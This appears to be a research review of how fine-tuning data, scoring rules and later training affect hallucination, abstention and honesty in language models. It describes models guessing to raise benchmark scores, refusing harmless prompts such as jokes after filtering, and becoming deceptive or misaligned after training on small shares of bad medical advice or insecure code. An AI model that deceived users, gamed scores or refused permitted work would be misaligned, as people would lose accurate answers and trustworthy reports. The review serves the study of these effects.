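The proof assumes that every statement in the training text is valid. Real text contains errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect those errors to make hallucination worse. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the framework defined a fact as anything that could appear in the source of the training text. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true.

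Hallucination is still avoidable in an assistant. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does simple arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never errs, but it no longer matches the text it learned from, so its $\delta$ is large. Their bound therefore applies to base models, which stay close to their training text, and SFT is one way to move a model away from that text. The proof shows that errors start in pretraining, but it doesn't show how many SFT then adds or removes.

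### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the survival of these errors on the way developers test models. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the guess is worth

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2$$

on average, and "I don't know" is worth nothing. Any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. Over a hundred questions, a model that knows 60 answers and abstains on the rest scores 60. A model with the same knowledge that guesses on the other 40 scores 68, and makes 32 false claims along the way.

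Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might still rate an abstention below a fair answer containing hallucinations. They argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help while the main tests keep rewarding guesses. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than $t$ confident. At $t = 0.5$ the penalty is one point, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The net score on AA-Omniscience already uses this one-point penalty.

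The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but a benchmark's scoring rule affects models only if developers use the scores to choose between models or training recipes, or build the same rule into reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which changing the scoring changed a model. The scoring could also affect which SFT data developers choose. A developer who picks the dataset that gives the highest benchmark accuracy may well pick the one that teaches the model to guess, and the examples would then still be part of the cause.

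### What later stages add to SFT

The developers of OLMo 3 published checkpoints after SFT, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. Becker and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on 500 biographies and 500 assorted subjects. They also fine-tuned the same base model, once on ordinary targets and once on knowledge-aligned ones, which contain only claims the base model can already recall.

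| Training | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: abstentions | Assorted subjects: claims supported | Assorted subjects: abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo's SFT | 30.7% | 9 | 77.9% | 7 |
| Then preference training | 45.7% | 200 | 76.6% | 25 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 51.8% | 229 | 78.5% | 29 |
| Becker's SFT, ordinary targets | 37.3% | 3 | 77.9% | 6 |
| Becker's SFT, knowledge-aligned targets | 47.3% | 120 | 82.7% | 40 |

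The biographies are good evidence for the view. Training after SFT raised the share of supported claims by 21 points, mostly through preference training. A model can raise this share by declining to write about obscure people, since abstentions aren't counted, but the final checkpoint also made slightly more supported claims than the SFT checkpoint (4,860 against 4,638) while writing about 220 fewer people. Unsupported claims fell from about 10,500 to 4,500.

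Knowledge-aligned SFT, with no later training, did slightly better on biographies than OLMo's preference-trained checkpoint. It gained 10 points over ordinary targets but lost about 30% of the supported claims. On assorted subjects, aligning the targets gained 4.8 points, while all of OLMo's later training gained 0.6. Even the two ordinary SFT datasets led to different results on biographies, 30.7% and 37.3%. These figures make it hard to call the choice of SFT data minor, although the official checkpoints and Becker's models differ in more than the factual content of their targets.

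A second comparison gives the view more support. Alibaba's finished Qwen 3 assistant, with 4 billion parameters, abstained on 243 of the biographies, and a knowledge-aligned SFT model built on the same base abstained on 252. The shares of their claims that were supported were also close, at 60.5% and 56.2%. Yet the finished assistant made 6,100 supported claims and the other model only 2,561. Full training seems to have produced similar caution with a much smaller loss of useful answers, though Alibaba also used different SFT data, and Becker and colleagues can't rule out that the assistant had seen test material.

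### When reinforcement learning undoes abstention

Later training can also make a model less likely to abstain. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Every problem had an answer, so the training never rewarded "I don't know". They then tested the models on problems with essential information missing, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of one such set before the training and 8% afterwards, and the other models also got worse.

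When Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded abstention on those, the abstention rate on unanswerable problems rose from 8% to 85%. On unanswerable factual questions, which the training didn't include, it rose from 9% to 99%. Accuracy fell by about five points on grade-school problems and seven on harder competition problems. They tested answerable questions only in mathematics, so the model might also be abstaining on many answerable factual questions.

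*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested Tülu 3, an open series of models, at successive stages of training. The benchmark has over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg when the user hasn't said what the dog weighs. SFT and preference training mostly made the model abstain more often, while reinforcement learning on mathematics and checkable instructions made it abstain less often. So reinforcement learning does not always produce the gain seen in OLMo.

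Kirichenko and colleagues also found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less often, on average, than the assistants they were built from. The models' reasoning often contained doubt, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution, but their answers don't reflect this. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is rewards that favour definite answers. However, both of their reasoning models, a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 and s1.1, learned to reason through SFT on another model's traces. Rewards may have shaped the model that wrote the traces, but the SFT examples passed the habit on. This evidence counts against the view that SFT data is a minor cause.

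Work from 2026 explains why rewards can push either way. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, consider a reward that pays $b$ for "I don't know", $r$ for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability $p$ when it answers, answering is worth $pr$, so training should favour it when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, a model that is right 70% of the time learns to answer, and one that is right 40% of the time learns to abstain. Shi's original training had $b = 0$, which favours answering for any model that is ever right. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on a 1.5-billion-parameter model solving grade-school problems, and no run above the threshold ended with the model abstaining on almost everything. The rule is a first approximation, because $p$ changes during training. In their logic-puzzle experiments, some runs that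 started just below the threshold recovered as the model's attempts improved.

Rewards for abstaining therefore need careful tuning. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studied search agents that look up answers before replying, reports that a reward of just 0.05 for abstaining led an agent trained from scratch to abstain 99.9% of the time. However, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards cut wrong answers without severe losses in accuracy, particularly in larger models. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), reinforcement learning improved abstention more than SFT did on an easier set of questions about dates and periods, but on a harder set the model avoided abstaining.

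### Whether the starting point matters

Defenders of curation reply that reinforcement learning has to start from the behaviour that SFT leaves behind. It can reward an abstention only if the model sometimes abstains. Bottman and Oblomkov give a formula for how hard one question pushes a model towards answering, when training samples $n$ responses to it and compares their rewards:

$$\text{expected push} = (n-1)\,h(1-h)\,(\mu_{\text{answer}} - \mu_{\text{abstain}})$$

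Here $h$ is the probability that the model answers, and the $\mu$ terms are the average rewards for answering and abstaining. If SFT leaves a model that abstains 1% of the time, $h(1-h)$ is 0.0099. If the model abstains 30% of the time, $h(1-h)$ is 0.21, so the same difference in reward has about 21 times the effect. With groups of eight responses, the first model would produce no abstentions in 92% of groups, so training would have no abstention to reinforce in those groups.

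The search agents and Tülu 3 both fit this account. Reinforcement learning on data that included unanswerable questions led an agent trained from scratch to abstain 52.2% of the time, but an agent that had gone through SFT first kept answering unanswerable questions. Tülu 3's abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply during SFT, and the later stages did not bring it back above the base model's level. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the SFT data had too few such questions.

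Other results show the effect of a model's starting point fading with further training. When a tenth of the problems were unanswerable, Shi's instruction-tuned Qwen model learned to abstain within about 50 training steps. The base model, which had no assistant training, took 100 to 150 steps but ended up abstaining on 81% of the problems with missing information, compared with 85% for the instruction-tuned model. Misra and colleagues' mathematics models also recovered from corrupt SFT data. But both results relied on a scorer that knew the right responses, so the effects of SFT may last longer on open-ended factual questions.

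Becker and colleagues did not put their knowledge-aligned models through preference training or reinforcement learning, so whether the gains from curation would survive those stages is untested. To find out, researchers could give the ordinary and the knowledge-aligned model identical later training, then compare their false claims, correct claims and abstentions. If the two models ended up alike, fine-tuning data would be a minor cause under that training recipe, and curators would do better to work on the problems and rewards used after SFT.

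## Should examples be true, or already known to the model?

A curator can keep true facts that the base model never learned if the copying view is right, but should remove them if the guessing view is right. Researchers have trained models both with and without these facts.

A short biography of Gustave Eiffel, used as a fine-tuning target, might make five true claims: he was a French engineer, his company built the tower in Paris, he designed the iron frame inside the Statue of Liberty, he was born in Dijon, and he graduated from the École Centrale in 1855. If the base model can recall everything except his birthplace and graduation year, filtering for truth would keep all five claims, while filtering for what the model already knows would keep only the first three.

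Filtering for true examples requires a reference, such as Wikipedia, to check them against. A filter for examples the model already knows is harder to build, because the model's knowledge can only be estimated.

### Ways to estimate what a model knows

The simplest way to estimate what a model knows is to ask it and use whatever it writes. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) bases a training method on this idea. A classifier first identifies whether a prompt needs factual knowledge. If it doesn't, as with a request to summarise a passage, the human-written answer stays as the training target. If it does, the base model sees a few solved examples and writes its own answer, which becomes the target without being checked. Asked about Eiffel, the model might give the three facts it knows and wrongly add that he was born in Lyon, and all four claims would go into the training data. Evidence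 Rewrite, a version of this method by Becker and colleagues that checks answers against Wikipedia, would remove the claim about Lyon.

*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the human-written target, splits it into single claims and measures the probability the model assigns to each one in its context. The paper's main method, UNIT, trains the model to give a full answer and then say what it is uncertain about. A variant called UNITcut deletes the uncertain claims from the target. Measuring probability takes little compute, but the result also depends on a claim's wording and position, so UNITcut could delete a well-known fact that is awkwardly worded and keep an obscure one that reads smoothly.

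In *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a method called NOVA, which keeps or drops whole examples.

1. The base model writes several answers to the prompt.
2. NOVA measures how far apart the answers lie in the model's internal activations. A wide spread suggests that the model is unsure.
3. Another model groups the answers that mean the same thing and finds the group that matches the target. If that group contains six answers out of ten, the target scores 0.6.
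4. NOVA divides this score by the spread to get the example's familiarity.
5. A separate model, trained on expert preferences, rates the example's quality. The examples with the best average rank on familiarity and quality form the training set.

This method would either include the Eiffel biography with all five claims or exclude it. It probably suits long targets poorly, because two full biographies seldom contain exactly the same claims.

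Recall Rewrite, also from Becker and colleagues, questions the model about each claim in the human-written target. A second model writes five questions per claim, the base model answers each question twice, and the second model judges whether each answer confirms the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Let $e_j$ and $d_j$ be the numbers of confirming and contradicting answers to question $j$. The claim counts as known if

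$$|\{j : e_j \ge 1\}| \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad |\{j : d_j \ge 1\}| \le 2.$$

At least two of the five questions must get a confirming answer, and at most two can get a contradicting one. The second model then rewrites the target without the unknown claims, or replaces it with an abstention if too little is left.

One target correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. This claim was removed because the base model answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of mass and energy combined. Another target correctly credited a lyric to the Beatles' "Dear Prudence". The model named a U2 song every time, so the whole target was replaced with an abstention.

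The rule also removes some claims by mistake. It removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596 because the model named a wrong city in response to three of the questions, even though it gave the right year in nine answers out of ten. About a fifth of the removed claims had no contradicting answers and were removed only because too few answers counted as confirmation.

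| Method | Starting text | The Eiffel target after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Truth filter | Human-written | All five claims |
| FLAME | The model's own | Three known claims, plus Lyon |
| Evidence Rewrite | The model's own | Three known claims |
| UNITcut | Human-written | Three known claims, if probability is a good guide |
| Recall Rewrite | Human-written | Three known claims, if the questions are good |
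| NOVA | Human-written or from a stronger model | All five claims or none |

### The model's own text against Wikipedia

Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, varied the source of the training text separately from the filter. They used the assistants Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, which are now several generations old. For each of about 7,200 people, they took the opening of the Wikipedia article as the human-written text and had the model write ten biographies. They then split both kinds of text into single claims.

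The external filter kept a claim if the person's Wikipedia page supported it. The internal filter was a truth probe trained on the model's activations for claims about 250 other people, so it kept roughly the claims that the model represents as true.

Length affects accuracy, so they kept the number of claims about each person the same in every version. As a control, they randomly selected the same number of self-generated claims. Another model then joined the claims into paragraphs. The results for Mistral on 932 people outside the training set were as follows.

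| Training text | Claims supported | Claims per biography | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Self-generated, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Self-generated, external filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Self-generated, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The two Wikipedia rows are the clearest evidence for the knowledge filter. Newman and colleagues treated every Wikipedia claim as true, so a truth filter would have removed nothing. Selecting only the claims that the model believed still raised the supported share by 12 points.

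Filtering self-generated text for truth also helped. The external filter did 16 points better than choosing the same number of claims at random, a control that the studies of wrong targets lacked. But when a model makes up a birthplace, the claim is usually both false and unknown to it, so the filter also removes most of what the model doesn't know. The gain therefore doesn't show whether the harm came from the claims being false or from the model not knowing them.

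Internal filtering produced the most useful training text, but Wikipedia supported only 85.6% of the claims in Mistral's self-generated biographies after this filtering, compared with 100% after external filtering. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true but missing from the page. If many were false, the result suggests that training a model on false claims it has already learned does little further damage.

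The probe favored vague claims, which are easier to support, and this may explain part of the internal filter's lead. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, the internal filter kept "Raumer published books" and dropped the claim that he became a professor at Halle, while the external filter did the reverse. After training on such text, the model wrote a biography of one man that consisted of the sentence "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence." Two people rated 100 of the model's biographies for detail, and both gave the top mark to 37%.

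The comparison between sources also has a flaw. Newman and colleagues trained for ten times as many steps on the Wikipedia text as on the model's text, because they had one Wikipedia passage per person and ten from the model. Gekhman and colleagues had found that unfamiliar facts do most of their harm when training is long, so the extra steps may have made Wikipedia look worse than it is.

On trivia questions, where answers are too short to be vague, the internal filter had no advantage. Mistral got 68.3% right before training and 44.2% after training on the correct reference answers, which supports the warning about unfamiliar facts. Training on its own answers gave 72.9% with the external filter and 71.0% with the internal one, a difference well within the variation between runs, and the model abstained on about a fifth of the questions. The similar results fit the idea that vagueness had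 helped the internal filter on biographies, though Newman and colleagues suggest that truth may matter more for short answers.

### The 2026 comparison

Becker and colleagues tested most of these methods on the small Qwen 3 base model, using prompts and human-written targets from OASST1, a public set of crowdsourced conversations. They then asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people. The unsupported counts below are derived from the other figures.

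| Training targets | Claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 36.0% | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 4 |
| FLAME | 34.0% | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 6 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 42.3% | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 6 |
| UNITcut | 45.1% | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite raised the share of claims that were supported by 20 points, but the model made only half as many supported claims and declined to write about half of the people. UNITcut raised the share by less, but it removed about a third of the unsupported claims while losing almost none of the supported ones.

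Becker and colleagues did not filter false claims out of the human-written targets. Crowd workers make mistakes, so some of the 8,199 claims that Recall Rewrite removed were presumably false, and part of its gain may come from removing errors.

### How abstentions inflate the gain

By another measure, Recall Rewrite looks far better still. FActScore, as Becker and colleagues use it, takes the supported share of each biography and averages these shares over all the prompts, counting an abstention as fully supported:

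$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{A + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{answered}} s_i}{N}$$

Here $A$ is the number of abstentions, $s_i$ is the supported share of biography $i$, and $N$ is the number of prompts. The score rises from 34.1% with human-written targets to 76.4% with Recall Rewrite. But the model abstained on 252 of the 500 prompts, and those abstentions account for 50.4 of the 76.4 points. The 248 biographies it wrote are only about 52% supported on average.

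The plain supported share also rises when a model skips the people it knows least about. Both models wrote biographies of the same 248 people. For these, the model trained on human-written targets averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, a supported share of 48.5%, while the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false, or about 56%. About 12 of the 20 points therefore come from leaving out difficult people, and about 8 from writing more accurately about the rest. If the model trained on human-written targets had declined the same 252 people as the Recall Rewrite model and changed nothing else, its FActScore would have been roughly 74%, almost the same as Recall Rewrite's.

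Identifying which people to leave out is still valuable. The ordinary model wrote biographies of 248 people whom the Recall Rewrite model declined to write about, and in 224 of them, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had been in the Eurovision Song Contest. Only one of the 248 biographies, the one about Brazilian president Lula da Silva, was mostly correct.

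The Recall Rewrite model's abstentions were less often justified on other tests. On 500 assorted subjects it abstained 55 times, and in eight of those cases the ordinary model's answer was mostly right. In one of them, about the blood thinner Lovenox, all 21 of the ordinary model's claims were correct. The Recall Rewrite model also declined 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, mostly jokes, poems and other requests that need little knowledge. It did this because the rewriting step had turned some harmless training targets into abstentions, including one for the prompt "Tell me a funny joke!"

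### Training on 100%, 50% or 0% known claims

Recall Rewrite removes unknown claims, rewords targets and adds abstentions together. To isolate the effect of whether the model already knows the claims, Becker and colleagues built three training sets from the same prompts. Each set had 1,777 ordinary targets and 302 abstentions, and the sets differed only in the share of factual claims that the model knew.

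| Known claims in the targets | Claims per target | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: abstentions | Assorted subjects: claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 | 79.0% |

The set with 50% known claims did almost exactly as badly as the set with none. If known claims offset unknown ones, it should have come out about halfway between the others.

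One possible explanation is how Becker and colleagues built the sets. For each target, they kept as many claims as they could while matching the required ratio. For a target with ten known claims and three unknown ones, the 100% version has the ten known claims, the 50% version has three of each, and the 0% version has only the three unknown ones. The 50% and 0% versions therefore contain the same unknown claims. If the harm depends on how many unknown claims the model trains on, and known claims don't reduce it, these two sets should give similar results.

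The abstentions suggest another explanation. All three sets contained the same 302 abstention targets, but the resulting models abstained on 214, 13 and 4 biographies. In the 100% set, the ordinary targets never include facts the model doesn't know, so only the abstentions show the model what to do when it doesn't know something. In the other two sets, some targets are abstentions but many others include facts the model doesn't know, so the examples teach no consistent rule. Kang and colleagues had found something similar with trivia, where "I don't know" targets worked as intended only when paired with unfamiliar questions.

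The test includes no proportion of known claims between 50% and 100%, the range that matters most in practice. The original OASST1 targets fall in this range, since Qwen already knew roughly 79% of their factual claims. A curator therefore can't tell whether removing half of the unknown claims would bring half of the benefit or almost none.

Target length was also uncontrolled and may explain part of the gap. The 100% set had the longest targets, and in the Evidence Rewrite runs, the version with longer targets also had the higher supported share.

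Another experiment fixed the number of abstention targets at 100 and varied the rule for calling a claim known. Under the usual rule, 43.9% of claims in biographies were supported, slightly below UNITcut's 45.1%, so much of Recall Rewrite's lead depends on the extra abstention targets. A stricter rule counted a claim as known only if both answers to at least three questions confirmed it. This raised the supported share to 49.8%, and the model made slightly more supported claims while abstaining about as often (65 times, compared with 66). The choice of claims therefore seems to matter on its own. On assorted subjects, however, the stricter rule reduced the number of supported claims by 13% and did not improve accuracy, which is consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that half-known facts are worth training on.

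### Why self-generated text needs a filter

FLAME made no improvement in the 2026 comparison because it trains on the model's own writing, which includes details the model hasn't learned. A biography normally gives a birthplace, so a base model supplies one whether or not it knows it. If the model guesses Lyon and the true birthplace is Dijon, training on either answer encourages the same guessing, and training on Lyon teaches an error as well. FLAME can also lose facts that the model knows but didn't mention.

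Newman and colleagues found much the same with Mistral, which did no better when trained on randomly chosen self-generated claims than on Wikipedia. But with Llama 2 and Gemma, such claims beat Wikipedia on biographies by 9 and 7 points, so unfiltered text sometimes helps. Lin and colleagues reported that their method made models more factual, but the method also included preference training for factual answers. Becker and colleagues tested only the fine-tuning step, on a small model whose drafts probably contained more guesses than a larger model's would.

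In both comparisons, true, human-written text worked poorly as training data when left unedited, and self-generated text worked better once researchers removed its unsupported claims. In both, filtering by what the model knew also led to a higher share of supported claims in long answers than checking against documents did. Becker and colleagues' evidence for this last point is weaker, because Recall Rewrite and Evidence Rewrite also start from different texts and add different numbers of abstentions.

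The filtered Wikipedia text in the study by Newman and colleagues met both standards, because its claims came from Wikipedia and passed the probe. With Mistral, it led to a lower supported share than self-generated text did under either filter, though the longer training on Wikipedia text may have lowered that share. Neither study applied both filters to self-generated text. Doing so would remove lucky guesses as well as "Lyon" and popular myths that the model treats as true.

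### What a more accurate model leaves out

Whether greater accuracy is worth the lost claims depends on how much harm a false claim does. Suppose each supported claim is worth one point and each unsupported claim costs $\lambda$ points. On biographies, Recall Rewrite beats UNITcut when

$$2{,}561 - 2{,}000\lambda > 5{,}043 - 6{,}100\lambda,$$

which means when $\lambda$ is above about 0.6. A user who minds a false claim as much as they value a true one should therefore prefer Recall Rewrite. On assorted subjects the models know more, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about 2.7. There UNITcut produced 8,111 supported claims and about 1,900 unsupported ones, against 6,157 and about 1,200 for Recall Rewrite, so the extra caution pays only if errors are costly. A medical service and a trivia app could reasonably choose different filters for the same model.

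The results for NOVA suggest that a knowledge filter can make a model more accurate without making it say less. Si and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on the 5% of examples that NOVA ranked highest among 52,000 instructions with GPT-4 answers. The model's FActScore on biographies was 50.5%, compared with 41.9% after training on the full set. It answered every prompt, so abstentions can't explain the improvement, and the average number of facts per biography rose from 32.0 to 33.8.

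More than half of that gain may be unrelated to knowledge, because three existing methods that don't use familiarity reached a FActScore of about 47% with the same amount of data. When Si and colleagues selected examples by familiarity alone, FActScore rose further, to 55.6%, but the score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 64.6 to 48.6. They attribute the fall to qualities the familiarity score doesn't measure, such as how complex the instructions are and how fluent the answers are.

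## How much incorrect data does it take?

Nobody can check every target in a large dataset, so a curator needs to know what share of the targets can be wrong before a model trained on them gets noticeably worse. Published estimates of this incorrect fraction range from 1% to 75%.

At the low end, *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* reports that models became less honest after training on data with 1% bad medical advice. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 1–5% for larger models. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) concludes that 10% incorrect data is enough to seriously harm GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers for the same model and first saw misalignment when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports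 misalignment at 5% bad data, but only on prompts that resembled the bad examples.

| Study | Models | Training data | Outcome measured | Compared with | Lowest fraction said to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 general instructions plus bad medical advice | Honesty under pressure; deception | Untuned model and clean data only | Honesty: 1%. Deception: 2% (Qwen), 30% (Llama) |
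| Liu and colleagues | Four models, 27B to 235B | A fixed set of general instructions plus bad medical advice | Honesty under pressure | Untuned model | 1% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6,000 answers on code, finance, health or law, some wrong | Answer quality in the same field; harmful answers elsewhere | Untuned model | 10% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6,000 answers, some insecure (code) or subtly wrong (health) | Harmful answers to 44 general prompts | Correct answers only | 25% (health), 75% (code) |
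| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Ordinary chat mixed with insecure code | Misaligned answers to eight questions, with and without a coding cue | Chat only | 5%, with the cue |

### What 1% did to honesty

The honesty scores come from MASK, a test that uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes, then repeats the question in a setting that gives the model a reason to lie. For instance, a model playing a salesman may believe that a product contains harmful substances but tell the customer that the product is healthy.

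*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* gives headline figures of a 25% fall for Qwen and an 8% fall for Llama on the "provided facts" part of MASK. Both falls are relative to the model's score before fine-tuning, so Qwen dropped from 58.8 to about 44, or nearly 15 points.

The figure for Llama doesn't match the paper's own detailed results below. Higher is better for the three honesty scores and worse for the deception rate.

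| Bad medical advice | Provided facts | Disinformation | Statistics | Deception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama | 47.8 | 48.0 | 70.8 | 26.9 |
| 0% (clean data only) | 62.8 | 42.4 | 29.2 | 25.7 |
| 1% | 50.4 | 28.8 | 29.2 | – |
| 2% | 43.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 | – |
| 5% | 44.2 | 28.0 | 24.0 | 21.1 |
| 10% | 39.4 | 39.2 | 17.7 | 26.0 |
| 20% | 33.9 | 27.2 | 15.6 | 23.5 |
| 30% | 35.8 | 28.8 | 21.9 | 30.6 |
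| 50% | – | – | – | 26.7 |

With 1% bad data, Llama scored slightly higher on provided facts than it did before fine-tuning. The 8% fall in the table occurred at 5% bad data. Training on clean data alone raised the score to 62.8, so the model trained that way is a better baseline than the untuned model. Compared with that control, Llama scored 12 points lower with 1% bad data, a drop of about 20%, so the paper's headline figure understates the case for harm at 1%.

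The statistics column shows the opposite problem. Fine-tuning on clean data alone cut that score from 70.8 to 29.2, and adding 1% bad data made no further difference. Someone who compared the 1% model only with the untuned one would wrongly attribute the 42-point loss to the hundred bad examples.

The deception rate comes from DeceptionBench, a set of 180 questions that counts cases where a model's reasoning agrees with its belief but its final answer contradicts it. Neither model's threshold on this measure deserves much weight. The paper puts Llama's threshold at about 30% bad data, where the rate was 4.9 percentage points above the control, or about nine questions. At 50% bad data, the rate was within a point of the control. Qwen's reported threshold of 2% rests on about seven questions. When the clean data came from a different instruction set, Dolly, Qwen's deception rate at 2% was slightly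 below the control's and did not rise steadily as the share of bad data increased to 50%.

In a related experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained Llama on its own conversations with simulated users seeking therapy, choosing those the users rated highest, rather than on bad answers written by anyone. Its deception rate was 27.9% when all the users were well-meaning, 30.5% when 10% were biased, 28.8% when 20% were, and 36.5% when all were. The overall rise is fairly convincing, but the increase at 10% is too small to distinguish from chance.

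### What 10% did to GPT-4o

Ouyang, T and Jin contradict themselves about the effect of small fractions of wrong data. In their conclusion, they describe a dramatic drop in performance and safety at 10% wrong data, but in their results section they call the effects of 10–25% insignificant. The detailed figures support the results section. For obviously wrong targets, a model judge graded about 100 answers per field as follows.

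| Wrong targets | Dangerous: finance | Dangerous: health | Dangerous: law | Excellent: finance | Excellent: health | Excellent: law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89 | 92 | 78 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 42 | 9 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 44 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 7 | 6 | 17 | 32 | 6 |
| 75% | 51 | 51 | 37 | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| 90% | 72 | 71 | 87 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

With 10% wrong data, "excellent" answers mostly became "good" ones, and none became dangerous. The number of excellent answers barely changed between 10% and 25% wrong data, or up to 50% in finance and law. The initial drop is more likely to have come from fine-tuning itself than from the errors, since more errors should have deepened it. Perhaps even the correct training answers were plainer than GPT-4o's usual ones. Ouyang and colleagues can't rule this out, because they trained no model on correct answers alone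 and plotted the untuned model as their "100% correct" point.

Dangerous answers became common only when half or more of the targets were obviously wrong. With subtly wrong targets, there were still none at 50%. On questions unrelated to the training data, harmful answers appeared only above 50%, and models trained on bad code gave none even at 90%. (The paper's table of these results for health repeats the finance figures exactly, so it adds no evidence.)

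Wang and colleagues used the same model and number of examples as Ouyang and colleagues, yet saw misalignment from health advice at 25%. One likely reason is that Wang's team sampled answers, while Ouyang's team always took the most likely token. Always taking the most likely token can completely hide a less common behavior, just as it hides scattered errors.

Wang and colleagues also found that the model's internal "toxic persona" feature became substantially more active at 5% bad data, for both code and health, while the misalignment score was still zero. This increase could serve as an early warning, but it isn't itself a change in behaviour. They don't present 25% as a safe limit, and they point to earlier work in which attackers changed a model's behaviour with much smaller fractions.

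### A percentage hides the count

These studies measured different things, so their thresholds needn't agree. A model might start to mislead people under pressure with much less incorrect data than it takes to make it recommend robbing a bank in reply to an ordinary question. It could do either while remaining accurate in the training subject. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, scores on general knowledge, mathematics and coding tests hardly changed when 5–20% of the training data was bad.

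The percentages also refer to datasets of different sizes. One per cent of 10,000 examples is 100, whereas 25% of 6,000 is 1,500 and 75% is 4,500. If harm depends on the number of bad examples, 1% of a million-example dataset would be worse than an entire dataset of 6,000 insecure programs, but if it depends on the fraction, the larger dataset would be much safer. None of the five studies in the first table varied the number and the fraction separately. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) notes the same problem in its own results, although its subject is not wrong answers but models that learn to follow reliable annotations in their training data. Its nominal 1% was 61 examples, and it notes that only mixtures of different sizes could show whether the number or the percentage mattered.

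*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the number of bad examples from the effect of their proportion. It held the number of bad examples at 600, which trained models to adopt a persona linked to the name Michael, and added increasing amounts of clean data. Adding clean data could make the effect stronger. But when the clean data consisted of general instructions, models almost never showed the persona, so the kind of clean data matters as well as the amount.

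There is also some evidence on how many examples it takes to misalign a model when all of them are bad. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and saved copies during training. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most strongly affected, showed no significant misalignment after eight training steps, or about 1,000 examples, although it had already learned nearly all of the coding task. Other models trained on 1,500 to 4,600 examples without significant misalignment. A hundred bad examples would be far too few to cause misalignment in that setting, though they tested insecure code and general attitudes, not medical advice and honesty under pressure.

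### How solid the low thresholds are

Liu and colleagues appear to confirm the 1% result in much larger models. When 1% of the fine-tuning data was bad medical advice, fine-tuning raised the dishonesty rate on the provided-facts part of MASK by about 30 percentage points for Qwen3-235B and about 24 for Seed-OSS-36B.

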